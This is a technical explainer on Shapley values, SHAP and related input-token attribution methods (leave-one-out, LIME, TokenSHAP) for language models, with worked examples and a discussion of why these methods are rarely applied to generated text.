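# SHAP and Other Input-Token Attribution Methods for Language Models, and Why They Are Rarely Used for Text Generation

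## Shapley values, SHAP and how language models write

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring each part of the input for how much it raised or lowered that output. For a model that predicts house prices, the parts might be floor area, age and postcode. For a model that processes text, they are usually words or pieces of words. The best-known feature attribution method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a shared payoff.

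Practitioners commonly use SHAP to explain the outputs of text classifiers and of tabular models, which take a row of a spreadsheet as input. They seldom use it to explain the text that chatbots and other large language models generate, even though these models also turn an input into numbers and SHAP can handle almost any model that does.

### From next-token probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens, with "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 of them for OpenAI's GPT-5) comes next. After the Krusty Krab question, the most likely next token was "No", at about 36%.

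Attribution work mostly uses the logarithm of this probability, called the log-probability. A token with probability 1 has log-probability 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values. For example, a probability of 36% corresponds to about -1.02. A rise of 1 in log-probability makes a token about 2.7 times as probable. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

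To generate text with such a predictor, a program picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this loop in *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks "all" and appends it, and in the next round "the" has a probability of 0.77. Everything the model has already produced, called the generated prefix, is therefore input to the next prediction, just like the words the user typed. A model that works this way is called autoregressive.

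A program can pick the most likely token every time, but more often it samples, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) describe the two common controls in *llmSHAP*. Temperature rescales the distribution, and top-p sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different texts, and a different token early on changes the context for every token after it.

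By contrast, a classifier takes in a text, such as a film review, and returns one probability for "positive" and one for "negative". Developers have often built such classifiers from encoder models like BERT, which don't generate text. An attribution method then only has to explain a single number, which is the same on every run.

A generative language model can also classify text. Jurafsky and Martin show that one can give it the context "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Explaining that comparison is no different from explaining a classifier. In a longer reply, each token after the first also depends on the reply tokens before it. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model first gives a high probability to "Charles", and then, with "Charles" in the context, to "Darwin". The support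 for "Darwin" comes partly from the question and partly from a word the model generated. Longer replies also require more scores. For a six-token reply to an eight-token question, *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* counts 48, one for each pairing of a question token with a reply token. Scoring the reply's earlier tokens as inputs to its later ones would add 15 more.

### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds. A game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$, that is, to every subset of the players. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

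$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket holds player $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$, which is the value with the player minus the value without. The fraction in front is the share of the $n!$ possible arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. *Transversality of the Shapley value* (Moretti and Patrone, 2008) describes players entering a room one at a time, each collecting whatever their arrival adds. In this account, the Shapley value is the average amount a player collects over all orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

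A player's Shapley value depends on how its presence changes what coalitions are worth, and its size matters only so far as it affects that. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, works through several parliamentary examples. In one, two parties hold 46 seats each, a third holds 5, and three more hold one each. Passing a bill takes 51 votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 if it cannot. The party with 5 seats gets a Shapley value of 1/3, the same as each party with 46, because any two of these three make a majority and none has a majority alone. The single-seat parties get 0 because their votes never turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

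Four properties single out the formula:

- Efficiency: the players' values sum to $v(N)$, the worth of the full group. This assumes that the empty coalition is worth 0; otherwise they sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.

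Shapley proved in 1953 that the formula above is the only rule with all four properties. Serrano finds this surprising because the formula uses marginal contributions, which none of the properties suggests, except perhaps the one about null players.

Shapley originally combined efficiency and the null-player property into a single condition, which is why the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms. According to Moretti and Patrone, he also worked with superadditive games, in which two separate groups never lose by merging. Text would often break that assumption, because adding the word "not" to a prompt can make an answer much less likely. But the theorem holds for any game with finitely many players, whether or not it is superadditive.

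Additivity is the most disputed property. Serrano calls it a mathematical convenience with little normative content, and the game theorists Luce and Raiffa objected to it in 1957. But the Shapley value can also be derived without assuming additivity. In 1985 H. Peyton Young replaced additivity and the null-player property with one requirement, that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry.

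### What SHAP added

To explain a model with this machinery, one treats the input features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Lundberg and Lee were not the first to do so, and they list three earlier methods built on the same idea. Their first contribution was to show that these three and three further methods, which looked quite different, all produce explanations of one form:

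$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i.$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if absent, $\phi_0$ is a starting value and $\phi_i$ is the feature's score. The explanation is a simple sum even when the model is complex. Methods that fit this form include LIME, which approximates the model around one input with a simple linear model, and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through a neural network.

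Lundberg and Lee then required three properties. Local accuracy means that the starting value and the scores add up to the model's actual output. Missingness means that an absent feature scores 0. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its score in the second must not be lower. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three, a result that Lundberg and Lee adapted from Young's theorem. So any method of this additive form whose scores are not Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency. By their account, such methods include LIME and DeepLIFT as first published.

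Lundberg and Lee made the idea usable. They defined the worth of a coalition of features as the model's expected output given only those features, and they provided methods for estimating the resulting values. One of these methods, Kernel SHAP, needs only outputs from the model.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in the same way. Online participants read about a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 if the patient had both and 0 with neither. They then divided the score of a patient with both. (The Shapley value gives each symptom 1.) Another group split prize money among three men. Lundberg and Lee report that participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. The groups were small, with 30 people in one and 52 in the other, and the games were simple enough to work out in one's head.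 The paper's other experiments used decision trees and a classifier of handwritten digits, and none of its experiments used a model that generates text.

### The capital of France

The numbers in this example are invented. A language model receives the prompt "The capital of France is", and we want to know how much "capital", "of" and "France" each contributed to the next token being "Paris". These three words are the players, and "The" and "is" always stay in the prompt. The value of a coalition is the log-probability of "Paris" when the players outside it are removed. Removing "of" never changes this log-probability, so we need only four values, one for each combination of "capital" and "France".

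| Words kept | Log-probability of "Paris" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither "capital" nor "France" | -9 | 0.01% |
| "capital" | -8 | 0.03% |
| "France" | -5 | 0.7% |
| "capital" and "France" | -1 | 37% |

Three players can arrive in six orders. In the three where "capital" comes before "France", "capital" raises the value by 1, from -9 to -8, and "France" later raises it by 7. In the other three, "France" raises the value by 4 and "capital" later raises it by another 4. The averages are (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 for "capital" and (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5 for "France", while "of" gets 0. The formula gives the same answer with more arithmetic. For "capital", the weights for the coalitions {}, {"of"}, {"France"} and {"of", "France"} are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the sum is 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 4 + 1/3 × 4 = 2.5.

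The three scores sum to 8, which is the full rise from -9 to -1, as efficiency requires.

Leave-one-out, which takes less computation, removes each word once from the full prompt and records the drop in value. Without "capital" the value falls from -1 to -5, a drop of 4. Without "France" it falls to -8, a drop of 7, and without "of" it does not change. These scores sum to 11, but there are only 8 units to explain. Alone, "capital" is worth 1 and "France" 4, but together they are worth 8, so 3 units exist only when both words are present. The Shapley value splits those 3 units evenly between the two words, while leave-one-out counts them in full for each word, which makes its total 3 too high. Naudot and colleagues use a simpler game to prove that leave-one-out scores need not sum to the total. In their game, two players are worth nothing apart and 1 together, but their leave-one-out scores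 sum to 2.

The leave-one-out scores are still correct. Deleting "France" lowers the total by 7, which is useful to know when deciding which word to delete. Shapley values serve a different purpose, which is to divide the total among the words.

The scores also depend on the scale of measurement. If the value is the probability of "Paris" rather than its logarithm, "capital" gets about 0.18 and "France" about 0.19. With the logarithm, one word's score was more than twice the other's, for the same words and the same invented model. Shapley's theorem determines how to divide the value of a given game, but whoever runs the method still has to choose the game, including the scale.

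### Why generated text is a separate problem

"Paris" is one token, so far the model has behaved like a classifier with a very long list of labels. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* argues that a language model is only such a classifier, and that SHAP and related methods therefore still apply, though they require some extra computation. Teaching notes from Calvin University also describe autoregressive generation as repeated classification. This describes the mechanism correctly, but *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), a paper on what such scores mean, concludes that attribution for generated text is not a straightforward extension of attribution for classifiers. Naudot and colleagues give two practical reasons for caution. The properties of Shapley values require each coalition to have one fixed value, which it lacks when the output is sampled randomly,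 and both Shapley values and language models take a lot of computation.

The repetition matters because people rarely want an explanation of one token. They want to know why a summary left out a warning, or which document in a long prompt led to a false statement. The output may be hundreds of tokens long, with each token drawn partly by chance and conditioned on the ones before. SHAP is common for tabular models and text classifiers but seldom used on generated text. This may be because the scores no longer mean what they do for a classifier, because they take too much computation, or because people who work with language models have found other tools more useful.

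## Applying SHAP to a language model's input

We made four choices in the example about the capital of France. We treated words as the players, deleted absent words from the prompt, used the log-probability of "Paris" as the value, and went through every arrival order instead of estimating the scores from a sample. Anyone who applies SHAP to a language model has to decide these four things, and different choices can give different scores for the same prompt and reply.

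### Choosing the players

The model's tokens are the obvious choice of players, but they are often poor units of meaning. The tutorial for Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, gives a Llama 2 chat model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and has it continue with his interests. The tokenizer can split "Palm", which is itself only part of the city's name, into "Pal" and "m", and a separate score for "m" is of little use.

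Captum therefore lets users define the players. The tutorial starts with five (name, city, state, occupation and pronoun). It then merges the name with the pronoun and the city with the state, because changing one without the other can produce a prompt that contradicts itself. The three remaining players form only eight coalitions, which is few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

Players can also be much larger. In another part of the tutorial, the model labels a film review as positive or negative, and the players are the four labelled reviews included in the prompt as examples. Each of the four lowered the probability of the correct label. When a model answers from retrieved documents, each document can be a player.

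*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, a framework that uses a grammatical parser to divide a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It keeps punctuation, chat-format markers and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) in every coalition. When the task is to answer a question about a passage, it keeps the question in every coalition too. This text gets no score, and its influence is included in the starting value $\phi_0$. The explanation can therefore show which sentence of the passage mattered, but not whether the wording of the question did.

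Merging players can change their total credit. Suppose three sentences raise the probability of an answer only when all three are present. Each gets a third of the credit. If two of them are merged into one document, that document gets half the credit, rather than the two thirds its sentences received separately. A document's Shapley value is therefore not always the sum of its sentences' values, and scores have to be recomputed when the grouping changes.

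### What stands in for an absent token

The simplest way to make a token absent is to delete it, which is Captum's default. The text tools in the SHAP library instead replace it with a placeholder, using the tokenizer's mask token if it has one and "…" if it does not. They can also replace a run of adjacent missing tokens with a single placeholder. BERT and similar encoders were trained to predict the words hidden by mask tokens, so the mask token is familiar input for them. Most chat models have no mask token, so they receive "…", which is ordinary punctuation to them.

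A third option is to swap in other words. The Captum tutorial replaces "Dave" with "Sarah", "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and "lawyer" with "doctor". This keeps the sentence natural but, as *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out, it changes what the scores mean. Deleting "Palm Coast" measures the effect of naming a city at all, while replacing it with "Seattle" measures the effect of naming Palm Coast rather than Seattle. Compared with Seattle, Palm Coast made "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely, but a different replacement city could reverse this result.

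Captum can draw replacements from a list and average over several draws, so that the result depends less on any one replacement. The tutorial lists four names, two cities and five occupations. Averaging is closer to Lundberg and Lee's definition of a coalition's worth as an expected output. SHAP's text tools build only one altered text per coalition, so they have nothing to average. All three ways of representing absence can also produce prompts that no user would write, and a model's behaviour on those may be a poor guide to its behaviour on the original.

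### Scoring the original answer

The value function turns each altered prompt into a number. For a one-token reply, this can be the log-probability of that token. For a longer reply, the value function usually measures how probable the original answer remains under each altered prompt. The program appends the original answer to the altered prompt and records the model's probability for each answer token, without generating new text. This is called fixed-output scoring, or teacher forcing.

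Monteiro Paes and colleagues write this as

$$S(x;y^{o},f)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\bigl(y^{o}_{t}\mid y^{o}_{<t},x;f\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the altered prompt, $f$ the model, $y^{o}$ the original answer, $\ell$ its length in tokens, and $y^{o}_{<t}$ its tokens before position $t$. Each term is the log-probability of one token of the original answer, given the altered prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. When the answer is a single token, the formula becomes the log-probability that people already use to explain text classifiers. Dividing by $\ell$ makes answers of different lengths comparable. It doesn't change the ranking of the input parts for any one answer, because it divides all their scores by the same number.

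One can also explain each reply token separately instead of summing over them. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* does this for the eight-token question about the Krusty Krab and a six-token reply. The procedure first computes Shapley values for the reply token "No". It then appends "No" to the input and computes Shapley values for the next reply token, a comma, and so on. It never removes the reply tokens it has appended. In the table below, $\phi_{i,t}$ is the score of input token $i$ for reply token $t$.

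| Input token | "No" | "," | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is | $\phi_{1,1}$ | $\phi_{1,2}$ | $\phi_{1,3}$ | $\phi_{1,4}$ | $\phi_{1,5}$ | $\phi_{1,6}$ |
| this | $\phi_{2,1}$ | $\phi_{2,2}$ | $\phi_{2,3}$ | $\phi_{2,4}$ | $\phi_{2,5}$ | $\phi_{2,6}$ |
| the | $\phi_{3,1}$ | $\phi_{3,2}$ | $\phi_{3,3}$ | $\phi_{3,4}$ | $\phi_{3,5}$ | $\phi_{3,6}$ |
| Kr | $\phi_{4,1}$ | $\phi_{4,2}$ | $\phi_{4,3}$ | $\phi_{4,4}$ | $\phi_{4,5}$ | $\phi_{4,6}$ |
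| usty | $\phi_{5,1}$ | $\phi_{5,2}$ | $\phi_{5,3}$ | $\phi_{5,4}$ | $\phi_{5,5}$ | $\phi_{5,6}$ |
| Kr | $\phi_{6,1}$ | $\phi_{6,2}$ | $\phi_{6,3}$ | $\phi_{6,4}$ | $\phi_{6,5}$ | $\phi_{6,6}$ |
| ab | $\phi_{7,1}$ | $\phi_{7,2}$ | $\phi_{7,3}$ | $\phi_{7,4}$ | $\phi_{7,5}$ | $\phi_{7,6}$ |
| ? | $\phi_{8,1}$ | $\phi_{8,2}$ | $\phi_{8,3}$ | $\phi_{8,4}$ | $\phi_{8,5}$ | $\phi_{8,6}$ |

The 48 scores come from six separate games, one per column, each with its own starting value.

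*Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, a worked example in the SHAP library's documentation, gives numbers for the input "I know many people who are Russian." and the output "They love their vodka!" The library measures log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is almost the same as log-probability for improbable tokens.

| Input token | They | love | their | vodka | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
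| I | -0.38 | 0.13 | -0.07 | 0.04 | -0.45 |
| know | -0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 | -0.01 | -0.18 |
| many | -0.16 | 0.25 | 0.30 | -0.13 | -0.13 |
| people | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.02 | -0.31 |
| who | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 | -0.06 | -0.12 |
| are | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 | -0.16 | -0.07 |
| Russian | -0.49 | -0.09 | -0.02 | 2.65 | 0.18 |
| . | 0.38 | -0.08 | -0.09 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total | -0.54 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 2.38 | -0.87 |

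The word "Russian" raises the log-odds of "vodka" by more than the total increase, since the other seven tokens together lower them slightly. When other nationalities replaced "Russian", the scores for "vodka" were 0.78 for "Italian", 0.73 for "German" and -0.52 for "American". The example is meant to show that such comparisons can reveal a stereotype in the model.

But the person running the example, not the model, supplied the sentence about vodka. Even with "Russian" in the input, the log-odds of "vodka" are -6.9, a probability of about 0.1%. The large score reflects a very unlikely word becoming about eleven times as likely. Fixed-output scoring works for any text, so a high score doesn't show that the model would have produced the word. Similarly, the model in the Captum tutorial continues the prompt about Dave with "travel, golf, and hiking", but the tutorial then computes scores for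 a different answer, which begins with playing guitar.

Shapley values are additive, so summing a row gives a token's score for the whole output, measured by the sum of the output tokens' log-odds. For "Russian", this score is 2.23. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the same property to get one score per input span from the SHAP library, which otherwise gives a separate score for every output token. Captum returns both the summed scores and the full table. In its tutorial, which has 18 input tokens and 15 output tokens, these are a list of 18 scores and a table of 270. The list is easier to read, but it doesn't show whether a token affected the whole answer or, like "Russian", mostly one word.

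### Comparing a new answer with the old one

Fixed-output scoring needs the model's probabilities. If a model returns only text, one has to let it answer each altered prompt and then measure how much the new answer resembles the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that turns text into a number in this way a scalarizer, and they tested five that need only text:

- Sim converts both answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and takes the cosine of the angle between them.
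- BERTScore matches the tokens of the two answers with each other by the similarity of their embeddings in context.
- BARTScore uses a second language model and measures how probable the original answer is when that model reads the new answer as its input.
- SUMM does much the same with a summarization model. It imitates what the SHAP library does when a model returns only text.
- Log NLI uses a model trained on logical inference to estimate the odds that one answer follows from the other.

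A diagram in the paper illustrates the procedure with the question of where Beyoncé was born. The original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". If an altered passage leads to the same answer, the scalarizer returns 1.0. The answer "Not in the context" gets 0.01, and "She was born in Houston" gets 0.4, although it answers the question as well as the original does. A scalarizer measures change in the text, which may not be the change the user cares about, depending on the question and the scalarizer.

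The choice of scalarizer affects which input parts rank highest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings from each scalarizer using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, correlations among the text-only scalarizers ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, but their correlations with fixed-output scoring were only 0.43 to 0.58. For question answering with Flan-T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, the ranges were 0.77 to 0.89 and 0.44 to 0.47. Each figure is an average over about 1,000 examples.

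The 0.95 is between BARTScore and SUMM, which is unsurprising because both used DistilBART, the model being explained, as their second model. Yet of the five scalarizers, these two agreed least with DistilBART's log-probabilities. Using the explained model evidently doesn't help much if it scores the similarity of two summaries rather than the probability of a summary given the article. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities wherever they are available, and BERTScore as the nearest substitute.

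SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* shows the difference on one news article about Welsh rugby. DistilBART's summary begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies says". With the model's own log-odds, the top three input spans for the word "New" are about Davies becoming chairman and succeeding the previous one, with scores of 1.06, 0.92 and 0.83. With the text-only method, the top span is about three players who joined a Paris club, with a score of 0.33. The two halves of that span scored only -0.02 and 0.03 with the log-odds. This is one word in one summary, but most readers would say that only the log-odds method gave its highest scores to the right sentences.

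### Estimating the scores

Computing exact Shapley values requires the value of every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. Eight tokens give 256 coalitions and 20 give about a million, so most applications estimate the Shapley values instead.

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition. It draws a random order of the players, starts from a prompt with none of them, adds them one at a time and records how much each changes the value. A player's estimate is its average change over many random orders. Within each order, the changes add up to the difference in value between the prompt without players and the complete prompt, so the averages do too, however few orders are drawn.

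Kernel SHAP gets the scores from a regression. It looks for the simple sum that best predicts the values of the coalitions, by minimizing

$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

$M$ is the number of players and $|S|$ the size of the coalition. The weight $\pi$ is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the fit must match their values exactly. Among the other coalitions, the smallest and largest get the most weight. With eight tokens, a coalition of one or seven tokens has a weight of 1/8, while a coalition of four has a weight of 1/160. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the fit uses these weights and includes all coalitions, the best-fitting scores are the Shapley values.

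We can check this on the "capital of France" example. With three players, all coalitions other than the empty and full ones have the same weight, 1/3. The fit must equal -9 for the empty coalition and -1 for the full one, so the scores must sum to 8. The sum of squares then splits into a separate part for each word. The best score for a word is the midpoint between how much it raises the value on its own and how much the value falls when it is removed from the full prompt. These two numbers are 1 and 4 for "capital", 4 and 7 for "France", and 0 and 0 for "of". The midpoints are 2.5, 5.5 and 0, which sum to 8 as required and match the Shapley values from before. In practice, Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of the coalitions, so the result is an estimate.

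For text, the SHAP library normally uses its Partition explainer, which computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. The SHAP documentation describes a hierarchy in which tokens form small groups, small groups form larger ones, and so on up to the whole text. Owen values average only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive together. Four tokens can arrive in 24 orders, but if they form two pairs, only 8 of these orders keep both pairs together. With a balanced hierarchy, the number of evaluations needed to compute exact Owen values grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with each new token.

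The drawback is that the scores depend on the hierarchy. Owen values equal ordinary Shapley values for linear models, but they generally differ for nonlinear models such as language models. SHAP builds the hierarchy from the text before it runs the model, and the result can be clumsy. In the rugby article, it split "£1.3m" at the decimal point and put the halves in different spans. *ShapBPT* (2026), which presents a method for images, describes SHAP's fixed hierarchies as too inflexible and replaces them with ones that follow the content of the picture.

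The number of evaluations also limits how finely the Partition explainer can divide credit. It works from large groups of tokens to small ones, and if it runs out of evaluations, it leaves the credit with a whole span. SHAP's *Partition explainer* presents this as suitable for text, where a contiguous passage is a sensible unit. In the rugby example, the first run ended with 32 spans of 7 to 59 tokens each. Someone who sees a sentence highlighted in such a plot can't tell whether every word in it mattered or only one.

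In a 2024 preprint, Monteiro Paes and colleagues wrote that they had found no paper describing this explainer. They had to study the library's code to learn how it handles models that return only text. People who report "SHAP values" for generated text are therefore often reporting Owen values of token groups, perhaps without knowing it.

### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, combined these choices into a method specifically for chat models. The players are tokens or longer strings, absent players disappear from the prompt, and the model writes a new reply for each altered prompt. The algorithm has six steps:

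1. Get the model's reply to the full prompt of $n$ tokens.
2. Get a reply to each of the $n$ prompts that lack exactly one token.
3. Get replies to a random selection of other token combinations. A sampling ratio $r$ sets the total number of altered prompts at about $r(2^n-1)$.
4. Compare every reply with the original one.
5. For each token, take the average similarity for prompts that contain it and subtract the average for prompts that do not.
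6. Normalize the results.

To compare two replies in step 4, TokenSHAP counts the words in each, gives less weight to common ones (TF-IDF) and takes the cosine between the two lists of weighted counts. This mostly measures shared vocabulary. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" score as similar, while "Yes" and "Correct" score zero because they share no words. Horovicz and Goldshmidt suggest looking for better measures of meaning.

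Step 5 gives all coalitions the same weight, so it does not produce Shapley values. Elsewhere in the paper, Horovicz and Goldshmidt describe a procedure that would. It picks a coalition size at random, then a random coalition of that size without the token, and averages the token's marginal contributions. Evaluating every coalition in step 5, including the empty one, gives the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from the 1960s that lacks the efficiency property. For example, if three words are worth 1 together and nothing otherwise, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 but a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4. Step 6 rescales the scores, which hides this gap.

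At the other extreme, with a sampling ratio of zero, only the prompts from step 2 remain. The token whose removal changes the reply most then gets the highest score, so the ranking is the same as in leave-one-out. The version that Horovicz and Goldshmidt published at a workshop in November 2024 contains a line that caps the total number of altered prompts at $n$. Taken literally, this line stops TokenSHAP from drawing any random combinations and reduces it to leave-one-out. The line may be a misprint, with "min" in place of "max".

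In one of two experiments, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions for chat models. A good method should score these words lower than the original ones. With TokenSHAP, the original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words' importance itself, and 0.017 with random scores. Random scores don't depend on which words were inserted, so they should show no gap on average. The 0.017 gap therefore suggests either a lot of noise or a flaw in the set-up, and either could account for about half of TokenSHAP's result. The paper reports no significance test and no comparison with leave-one-out or any other attribution method.

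The other experiment compared estimates at different sampling ratios with the scores from full sampling. When the prompts from step 2 were always included, ratios of 0 and 0.1 were about equally accurate, and accuracy improved only at ratios of about 0.4 and above. If that held for a 20-token prompt, it would take more than 400,000 replies to get better estimates than by removing one token at a time. The abstract also reports better alignment with human judgments, but neither experiment used human judges.

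### Other models and limited access

The recipe needs only a function from inputs to numbers and a way to hide parts of the input. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* applies it to a sentiment classifier with just these two things. For models that produce text, the SHAP library has a wrapper for fixed-output scoring. This wrapper works with encoder-decoder models, which many translation and summarization systems use, and decoder-only models, which most chatbots use. Another SHAP wrapper scores the most likely next tokens, ten by default. The fixed-output wrapper also accepts images. For a model that writes captions, the players are regions of the image, and the table has a row for each region and a column for each word of the caption.

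Applying SHAP this way doesn't require knowledge of a model's architecture, but it does require log-probabilities, which a commercial API (the interface through which programs send requests to a hosted model) may not supply. In the capital of France example, suppose the API returns only the most likely next word, and that this is "Paris" for the full prompt and something else whenever "capital" or "France" is missing. The value is then 1 for the full prompt and 0 otherwise, so both words get a score of 0.5. With log-probabilities, "capital" scored 2.5 and "France" scored 5.5. The text-only scores miss this difference because they don't reflect changes in probability that are too small to change the most likely word.

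Some APIs return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each position. This is better, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that altering the prompt can make the original answer so improbable that it drops off the list. Without "France" in the prompt, "Paris" has a probability of 0.01% or 0.03% and would probably not be among the 20 most likely tokens. The user then has to make up a log-probability for it. Using -7 in both cases gives scores of 2 and 4.

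Longer answers are also harder to score because the log-probabilities are usually for the text that the model has just generated. Under an altered prompt, that text may differ from the original answer after a word or two, and the log-probabilities from that point on no longer measure how likely the original answer is. Fixed-output scoring needs log-probabilities for text that the user supplies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues got these for IBM's Granite 3.3 model by sending the prompt and the original answer together and requesting zero new tokens. They could not reliably get them for DeepSeek-V3, although its weights are public, because they used it through an API. Captum's methods and TextGenSHAP, a faster variant for long documents, also depend on output probabilities.

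The main providers differ in what they return, and access has not generally widened in 2026. OpenAI's API documentation page *Create a model response* describes an option to return log-probabilities for the output text, along with a list of top alternatives. Users have found that this option does not always work. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, active until March 2026, reports that a request for the 20 most likely tokens worked on GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. Another thread from January, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports empty lists whenever the user also asks for output in a fixed data format.

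Google has withdrawn log-probabilities from newer Gemini models. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported that they still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. A reply on Google's developer forum said that 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* had listed Gemini among the models that provide the top few log-probabilities.

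Anthropic's documentation from the time of Claude Opus 4 lists the log-probability setting as ignored in Claude's OpenAI-compatible interface. SHAP therefore has to work from the text of the replies for Claude and the Gemini 3 models, and its rankings may agree only loosely with those based on the models' own probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has every log-probability and can use the method in full.

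## Other ways to score input tokens

Some alternatives to SHAP also alter the prompt and measure the change in the output, so they need roughly the same access to the model. Others calculate scores from the model's gradients or attention weights. These methods run the model far fewer times, but only someone who has the model's weights can use them.

The choice of method affects the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of this disagreement to the methods' different assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. Two methods can therefore rank the same words differently without either containing a mistake.

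### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out score of part $i$ is the value of the full input minus the value without that part:

$$\text{LOO}_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

For a prompt with $n$ parts, leave-one-out takes $n+1$ runs, one on the full prompt and one with each part removed. Researchers often use it as the reference when they test methods that need less computation.

In the capital of France example, leave-one-out double-counted the credit that two words shared. With redundant inputs, it makes the opposite error. In an example from Captum, a model predicts golf as Dave's hobby if he is a lawyer or if he lives in Palm Coast. Removing either fact changes nothing because the other is enough, so both score 0, even though removing both would make golf much less likely. Shapley values would split the credit evenly. The same problem occurs with leave-one-out whenever two retrieved documents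 state the same fact.

Running the model once per part also takes a lot of compute when the context has hundreds of sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute by scoring large blocks of text before smaller ones, and by using a smaller model in place of the one under study. Smaller stand-ins produce scores that agree less with the original model's.

### LIME and ContextCite

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution describe how LIME works on text. It masks random sets of tokens, runs the model on each altered prompt, and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the token scores. The regression has the same form as in Kernel SHAP, but the weight $\pi$ is larger for prompts closer to the original, and the scores need not be Shapley values.

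LIME's scores depend on how the user weights the prompts. Suppose each missing word halves a prompt's weight in the capital of France example. The best fit then gives "capital" 3 and "France" 6. These scores lie between the Shapley values (2.5 and 5.5) and the leave-one-out scores (4 and 7), because the fit gives more weight to prompts with fewer missing words. The LIME scores sum to 9, although the log-probability rose by only 8.

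LIME's scores also vary from run to run with the random sample of prompts. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out that if the output is constant across the neighbourhood LIME samples, an input can score zero even though a larger change to it would alter the output.

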